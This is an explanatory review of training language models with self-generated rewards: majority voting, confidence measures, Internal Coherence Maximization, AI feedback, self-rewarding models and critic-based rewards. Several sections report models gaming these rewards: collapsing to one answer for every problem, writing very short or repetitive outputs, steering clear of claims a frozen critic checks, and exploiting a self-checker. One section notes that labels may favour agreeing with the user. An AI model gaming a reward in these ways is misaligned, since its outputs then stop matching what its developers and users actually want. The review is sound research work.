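| Average log-probability | $\frac1T\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$ | Likely tokens in the output |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Likely tokens and few of them |

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is at its maximum of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, self-certainty rises to 0.43 and entropy falls to 0.94. He and colleagues call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", although it depends only on the tokens the policy sampled.

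None of these numbers is the probability that an output is correct. A model with high confidence in a wrong formula gets a high reward for using it. Yang and colleagues add that different measures of uncertainty can rank the same outputs differently, so the choice of measure also affects what the model learns.

### Early gains, then one answer for every question

Zuo and colleagues trained on small benchmarks. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same voting reward on larger training sets and tested the model on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per problem and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With the voting reward, peak accuracy was roughly double the original. On two of the three training sets, it matched the best accuracy from training on true answers.

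On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, rewards based on voting at first worked about as well as rewards based on true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because every rollout agrees with the vote.

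Shafayat and colleagues found that they could prevent the collapse by having the original model vote once on each problem and using those answers as pseudo-labels throughout training. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem then scores badly, because the pseudo-labels differ between problems. Accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes, which weakens Zuo and colleagues' argument that voting works partly because the labels improve along with the model.

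Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also worked, with accuracy close to that of training on the whole set with true answers. The researchers selected these problems either by how often the original model was right or by the winning answer's share of the vote. Only the first method needs true answers. A simpler remedy was to stop training early, and true answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find a good stopping point.

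### Why voting sharpens the policy

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later failures by *sharpening*, in which training moves probability onto outputs that the policy already favours. Their derivation starts from the usual objective of raising the reward while staying close to a given policy. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at round $k$. The next policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

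To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with a constant $Z$ to make the total 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

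With voting, $r$ is 1 for every output that ends in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer, a full update takes it to

$$p^*_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose $\beta=1$, the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40, and the right answer has a probability of 0.35.

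| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The wrong answer's five-point lead was enough to nearly eliminate the right answer. If the right answer had started at 0.40, it would have risen to 0.93 instead.

The probability keeps rising in this example because each round measures divergence from the latest policy. An ordinary KL penalty measures it from the policy at the start of training. With $\beta=1$, such a penalty would hold the wrong answer's probability at 0.64 however long training went on. But developers use much smaller values. At the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of the wrong answer can grow by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so the penalty would hardly restrain the policy.

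### The theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that $p_k$ approaches 1 under repeated updates, with $1-p_k$ shrinking geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that voting drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The newer theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability.

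Rising probability is not enough for either conclusion. If $p$ starts at 0.40 and successive updates add 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, it rises forever but never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix in fact uses a stronger assumption. It describes a real update as covering a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to the optimum,

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1}-p_k),$$

and requires every $\eta_k$ to stay above some fixed positive number. Convergence is then geometric, but slower than the theorem states. Once the error is small, an update with a constant fraction $\eta$ multiplies it by about

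$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

For $\beta=1$, this factor is 0.37 with full updates and 0.94 when each update covers a tenth of the distance. With these smaller updates, the wrong answer in the example takes 38 rounds instead of three to reach a probability of 0.93. The error shrinks more slowly while it is large, and the first full update multiplies it by only 0.59. One inequality in the proof therefore holds only in the limit, but a slightly weaker bound repairs the proof.

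He et al. tested their assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts at each step. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. Most of the paper's other experiments used eight rollouts, so few that chance can change which answer wins the vote.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this sampling noise from the case where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins the majority vote 73% of the time with nine rollouts and about 95% of the time with 65. More rollouts make the vote more consistent, which helps only if the model's most likely answer is right.

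Wang and colleagues make the training update more cautious when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a stricter voting threshold, along with negative labels that rule out some answers. Neither Wang and colleagues' method nor the stricter threshold can detect a wrong answer that most rollouts share. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards every minority answer, including correct ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers before the vote, which adds evidence that the model's own rollouts can't supply.

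The theorem explains how training entrenches a wrong answer, but not how accuracy collapses to nearly zero. If every problem kept its original majority answer, the model would end up as accurate as its first round of votes, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. For accuracy to collapse, the majority answers must change during training. The same network answers every problem, so an answer that training reinforces on some problems can presumably spread to others.

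### How each reward fails

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on the DAPO problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, training on the voting reward at first matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update batch and the KL penalty. Voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. This fits the theory, because more consistent votes sharpen the policy faster. Making many small updates from the same set of rollouts caused collapse within 20 steps, probably because the votes no longer reflected the current policy. A KL penalty of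 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The confidence rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas:

- **Sequence probability** produced very short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, but a hundred such tokens have one of about 0.00003.
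- **Token entropy and average log-probability** led to repetition. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, their average log-probability is −0.69. Adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.08.
- **Self-certainty** declined gradually, as voting did, and did not collapse within one pass. It was stable under most settings but also improved the model less.

Averaging over length removes the incentive to be brief, but easy tokens then dilute the effect of the uncertain ones. Voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer.

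He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for intrinsic rewards. Their evidence is strong for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where they tuned five rewards separately, but other models varied widely in how long they lasted. With voting as the reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked reasoning still had more than 80% of its rewards correct at the end of its run. The larger Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, even though Zuo et al. had found that larger models reached higher scores.

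### Results on other models and subjects

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) is a broader comparison that tested voting and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models, with 1,024 training problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Voting produced lasting gains in mathematics and science only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B also improved at first on science, but it collapsed after 500 steps, when it had begun to converge on a single output.

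Rahman and colleagues' result for self-certainty looks worse than the one He and colleagues reported, but the two may be compatible. Rahman and colleagues trained for longer and on different models, while one pass through DAPO takes only about 270 steps in He and colleagues' setup. A slow decline might not show up in such a short run.

Rahman and colleagues then got voting to work on Llama-3.2-3B, where it had failed before, by first training the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Both steps helped. When the second step used only final solutions, without the reasoning, voting still failed. This matches the stability of the DeepSeek version of Qwen, which had also learned from worked reasoning.

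The experiments also relied on true answers in ways that aren't apparent from the reward. The researchers used only worked solutions with a correct final answer, and kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Someone with unlabelled problems couldn't apply either filter and might see worse results.

### Training on a few problems

To test whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces them, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, using average log-probability rather than voting as the reward. The model's greedy (likeliest-token) answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in what it already did.

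Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. In all six runs, the same two unseen problems went from wrong to right. These were also the two that had done so in the first experiment, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening, and the result is little evidence of how often such transfer happens.

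The amount of training data had a clearer effect. He and colleagues trained with voting on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each time. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held across three random seeds each for 32, 128 and 512 problems. With 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting distribution was only about half that with 512. The researchers suggest that the model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour, whereas hundreds of problems push it towards one strategy for all of them. This would also explain why TTRL is stable on AIME's 30 questions.

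A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Training evidently taught the model something useful other than the answers, perhaps how to present a solution. Rahman and colleagues note that even random rewards sometimes match true ones, so a higher score alone does not show that the votes carried useful information.

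### Collapse as a measurement

He et al. also use the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. They define the *Model Collapse Step* as the point in voting-based training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would give. If a model collapses later, its most common answers are presumably right more often, so it should also gain more from ordinary training. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, later collapse went with larger gains. It predicted them at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its chance of at least one success in 256.

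With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers. Using fewer tokens is useful to a developer choosing between models, but seven models are too few to show how reliable the ranking is.

The paper describes the measure as needing no true answers, but defines it using agreement with true rewards, which can only be calculated from true answers. A developer could instead watch for the voting reward to approach 1, but that would also happen if the model had learned to solve its training problems.

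### Answers in free text

Voting depends on a program that can extract the final answer from each rollout and recognise equivalent ones, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Mathematics problems suit voting because models can put the answer in a marked box. Shafayat and colleagues excluded rollouts without a readable answer from the vote. Summaries of the same article almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote and none would have a majority.

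EMPO, short for Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, replaces exact matching with a comparison of meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, put two outputs in the same cluster if each implies the other. For mathematics a set of text patterns is enough to do this, and for free text a small language model can decide. If output $i$ falls in cluster $c$, its reward is the share of the $G$ rollouts in that cluster:

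$$r_i=\frac{|c|}{G}$$

Unlike a vote, this reward distinguishes a strong runner-up from an isolated answer. Suppose eight rollouts form clusters of four, three and one.

| Cluster size | Voting reward | Voting advantage | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

If the right answer is in the cluster of three, EMPO pushes it down much less than voting does. It still favours the largest cluster, so it sharpens the policy too. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues measure how spread out the clusters are by their entropy,

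$$H=-\sum_c \frac{|c|}{G}\log\frac{|c|}{G},$$

and skip questions for which $H$ is very high or very low. High entropy means that the rollouts hardly agree, and low entropy means that there is little left to learn and a risk of overconfidence. A confident wrong answer may escape further reinforcement this way, but it doesn't get corrected.

On mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%. For free text, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics, which raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. Unlike Zuo and colleagues, they kept the test questions out of training. But MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so the result doesn't show that the model wrote better answers.

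Extending EMPO to summaries or conversation would be harder. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and then neither implies the other. A strict comparison would put almost every summary in its own cluster, so they would all get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. With a looser comparison, the largest cluster would contain summaries that mention the facts the model selects most often, and a better summary that selected different facts would get a lower reward.

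## Rewards from labels and verdicts the model produces

Majority voting doesn't work for summaries, but a language model can label thousands of claims such as "summary A is better than summary B" as true or false. Developers can then fit a reward model to those labels, as Böhm and colleagues did with human ratings. They can also skip the reward model and have a language model grade each rollout directly. Neither design needs people to rate outputs for the task, though people still write instructions on what the model should look for.

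### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a labelling method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and a set of unlabelled claims. ICM then searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. If the labels all follow one idea that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each label should be easy to predict.

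Let $D$ be the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. Its score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues call the sum *mutual predictability*. For each term, a program puts the other labelled claims in the prompt and records the model's probability for $y_i$. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I(D)$.

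An example with four claims shows why the method has to deal with contradictions:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The claims come from Wen and colleagues, but the probabilities below are invented. Each is the probability that the model assigns to a label given the other three labels.

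| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −32.5 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |

The first set of labels is nonsense but very predictable, because after three examples labelled "True" the model predicts a fourth. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, which makes four contradictions, but with $\alpha=50$ a penalty of 4 is far too small to stop this set from scoring highest. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly, which rules out the first row and leaves the sensible second row with the highest score.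 The third row is also coherent, since its labels consistently favour the more harmful option. It scores lower than the second only because the model associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

The search works as follows:

1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one that a consistency rule links to a labelled claim, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest. The search can also return to a labelled claim, so it can undo early mistakes.
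3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at $T=10$, but only a 0.7% chance at $T=1$. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape from a poor set of starting labels. The search took two to four steps per claim on average.

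Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on a set of paired responses. On a set of factual questions, this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately.

### Accuracy and the sun poems

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels for three tasks. For TruthfulQA, the models had to judge which answers to a question were true, where the false ones reflected common misconceptions. For GSM8K, they had to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. For Alpaca, they had to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

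| Source of training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Benchmark's true labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | |
| One human annotator per pair | | | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to text generation, but its test still relied on people, because the correct answer was the majority vote of four annotators. A single annotator's labels are noisy, which may be why ICM did better than training on them. Accuracy alone doesn't explain ICM's results, though. When the researchers randomly flipped some true labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models that saw them as examples did clearly worse than models that saw ICM's labels, whose errors at least fit how the model represents the task.

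The researchers also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only the preferred poem mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun. A publisher with a house style, or a reader with unusual tastes, would have the same problem and need to supply some labels.

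Two follow-ups tested ICM on questions of values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that ICM labelled everyday moral judgements with at least 81% accuracy on four open models. It was much less accurate at comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, at 60% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the survey answers of people in different countries. Accuracy was 71.7% using examples with ICM's labels and 71.2% using examples with true labels. But ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. High average accuracy can therefore hide poor predictions for groups whose views the model doesn't know well.

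### Later tests of ICM

Much simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gains. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues prompted pretrained models with a few randomly labelled examples. This closed 53–93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples, so part of ICM's improvement came from showing the model what the task looked like. They then tried *bootstrapping*, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. Combined with consistency rules, it closed 83–100% of the gap. With fine-tuning instead of examples in the prompt, the figure was 91–99%.

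These results held for about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly another ten points, while the simple methods improved much less, did not improve, or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a small training set mostly brings out what the model already knows, while a larger one can teach it something new.

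They also found that ICM's TruthfulQA result was not fully unsupervised, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the true labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the benchmark puts London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg in the same group. A model that knows London is a capital can get the label for Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about Saint Petersburg.

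The team could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca with the published code and original settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels, as early stopping does for majority voting.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made the tasks harder in ways that they expect real ones to be. They used bootstrapping as a cheaper stand-in for ICM, and also tested methods that look for a "truth" direction in a model's internal activations. All of these methods had trouble:

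- **Misleading cues.** For each mathematics problem, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. On political statements, almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.
- **Rare failures.** The task was to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them ranked more than 75% of such pairs correctly. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 87% with the larger model.
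- **Questions without a right answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

The first result is the most worrying for reward training. A reward model fitted to such labels could reward a policy for agreeing with the user rather than for being right, and developers without true labels might not notice.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They started with 5,000 pairs of responses and the claim that one response in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. Long conversations don't all fit in one prompt, so they changed the labelling procedure to split the data into parts, fine-tune a copy of the model on all but one part, and have that copy relabel the part left out. When two labels contradicted each other, the program kept the one the model was more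 confident about.

The researchers used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to produce labels, then fine-tuned the same model on them to make a reward model. They trained an assistant against it for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model fitted to production-grade human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat.

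The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a third reward model gave the two assistants similar scores, but people might rate them differently. That model was probably trained on human preferences, in which case the test used human ratings indirectly. It also belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the labels, so the two may share biases that human readers don't have, such as toward a certain tone.

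ICM does less well when the reward models are compared directly. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known, the ICM reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet was right 79% of the time. The one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two difficult subsets, most of the reward models were close to guessing, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than human labels. Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles that an assistant should follow and to check that the model has understood them.

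### Preferences from a prompted model

ICM avoids prompting the model directly for a verdict, since pretrained models answer such questions poorly. Models trained to follow instructions answer them much better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) prompts such a model to compare two outputs and uses its answers in place of human preferences.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared preference labels from a language model directly with human feedback, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The prompt describes the task, may give some worked examples, shows a text with two candidate responses, and ends with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The program takes the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them to sum to 1. In one version, the prompt tells the model to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the model writes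 an explanation before choosing. This consistently brought its choices closer to those of human raters.

The order of the candidates affected the answer, especially with smaller models, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the model gives summary A a 75% chance of being better when A comes first but 45% when it comes second, the label is 60% for A. The reward model learns to predict this probability instead of a simple win or loss.

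In the main experiment, the largest PaLM 2 model labelled pairs to train the smallest one. People then compared the results.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a model of the policy's size preferred to the starting policy | 68% | |
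| Direct grading preferred to the starting policy | 74% | 66% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either kind of training. A refusal also counts as harmless, so the result doesn't show that the responses were more useful.

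This is better evidence than the comparison of the two Claude assistants because people made the final judgement. However, as in the earlier work of Stiennon and colleagues, policies trained with either kind of feedback wrote longer responses, which human raters may favour. Both policies still beat the starting policy after a correction for length, but on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the same correction left no meaningful improvement from either kind of feedback.

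Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They still needed some human labels to choose the prompt for each task, which they judged by how often its answers agreed with human preferences. The labelling model had already learned to follow instructions, though not through reinforcement learning. Combining human and AI feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

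### Grading each rollout directly

The last row of the table comes from a version without a reward model. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes, so they asked a language model to grade every rollout from 1 to 10 during training. They used its probability for each grade to calculate an average:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

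If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a grade of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Rescaling it from the 1–10 range to between −1 and 1 gives about 0.36. The average can separate two summaries that would both get a 7 if the program used only the most likely grade.

In summarisation, raters 60% of the time preferred summaries from direct grading to those from a reward model trained on labels from a model of the same size. In the dialogue task, the grader and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved by training on that model's own grades. A grader may favour text that resembles its own, a bias called *self-preference*. People preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, so any such bias did not cancel out the benefit here, but the figure doesn't measure that bias.

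### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated this process over several rounds so that the model might improve as a judge as well as a writer. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, grades them, and learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. Its training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the pairs without fitting a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

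$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of the round. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The coefficient $\beta$ acts much like the weight of a KL penalty.

The grading prompt awards up to five points, one for each criterion:

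1. The response is relevant and gives some information.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It clearly comes from an AI assistant's perspective and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous.

None of the criteria explicitly covers correctness, though "expert knowledge" comes close. A confident, well-organised answer with a false claim could score highly. The fourth criterion partly rewards style, and its demand for comprehensive answers may encourage length, while the fifth discourages it.

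Yuan and colleagues report that after three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B scored above GPT-4 0613, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on AlpacaEval 2.0. Another language model compares the responses on that leaderboard, so the result shows that training on one model's preferences produced responses that another model also preferred. It is weaker evidence about human preferences than Lee and colleagues' comparisons.

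Later work kept the same prompt. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) changed how the method chooses its pairs. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics. This is consistent with the prompt, which hardly mentions correctness. The paper's method grades individual reasoning steps.

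### A critic that looks for the worst error

A *rubric-based reward* scores a response against a list of criteria for the task, or even for the particular input, instead of using one general scale for every response. A biography might have to get each date right, for example, and a program might have to handle an empty input. Separate criteria make it clearer why an output lost reward, but long lists take a lot of work to check and may still miss something.

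In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trained critic chooses which criterion to check. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if output $y$ meets criterion $c$ for input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. An output that must meet every criterion is only as good as its worst one:

$$\min_{c} R(x,y,c)$$

The critic is trained to find that worst criterion. For a biography, it picks out a claim that is probably false, and an external program checks the claim. If the claim is false, the biography gets 0 and the critic gets 1. If it is true, the biography gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The generator and the critic both train with DPO. The external check decides each case, whereas RIVAL always counts the strong model's translation as the better one.

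Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. They checked claims with FactScore, which compares them with Wikipedia. FactTune-FS, the main competing method, checks every claim in every biography. ArmoRM is a reward model that gives one overall score. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
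|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC made fewer errors than FactTune-FS, though it also stated slightly fewer correct facts. It needed less than a fifth of the checks because it checked about four claims per biography instead of nearly thirty. Its reward is coarse because a biography gets 0 if the critic finds an error, whether it contains one error or ten. A biography with errors gets the full reward if the critic misses them.

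An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B shows why the critic has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a trained one. But the generator had learned to avoid the claims that the frozen critic usually questioned, and it produced only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. The critic can reduce the number of external checks, but those checks still have to be reliable. When random answers replaced them, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% before training.

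FactScore was used for both training and evaluation, so any mistakes it makes could have raised the score. The main results also don't include human ratings, and a biography can be accurate but badly written. The method needs no reference biographies, but it relies on Wikipedia articles that people wrote.

For programming, the critic proposes test cases. RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on several coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that used a fixed set of tests and eleven times as many problems. The frozen critic got worse here too. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after several rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

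### Self-verification on Countdown

He and colleagues tested whether a model can do the checking itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one solution is $2\times3+7$. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one only requires calculating the result and seeing which numbers were used. The expression $7+3+3$ also equals 13, but it uses 3 twice and leaves out 2, so a careful checker should reject it.

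The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to check the numbers, the operators and the result and to answer "True" or "False". The researchers compared three rewards: self-verification, average log-probability, and the verdict of a program that calculates whether the expression is right.

The paper is ambiguous about whether the self-verification models were trained on the scoring program's verdict or on the model's own True or False answer. One sentence says that the researchers used the program "for reward score computation", which could mean that it supplied the reward in every run. But the paper also describes the "Self-Verify Reward" as the "proxy reward used during training", lists training on the program's verdict as a separate comparison, and reports how often the reward was accurate, which would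 be pointless if the program had supplied it. The program evidently supplied the reward only in the comparison run, and otherwise measured the results.

Self-verification led to higher accuracy than average log-probability for both models. Around step 200, its rewards became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The run avoided the collapse that sharpening had caused with voting and confidence rewards.

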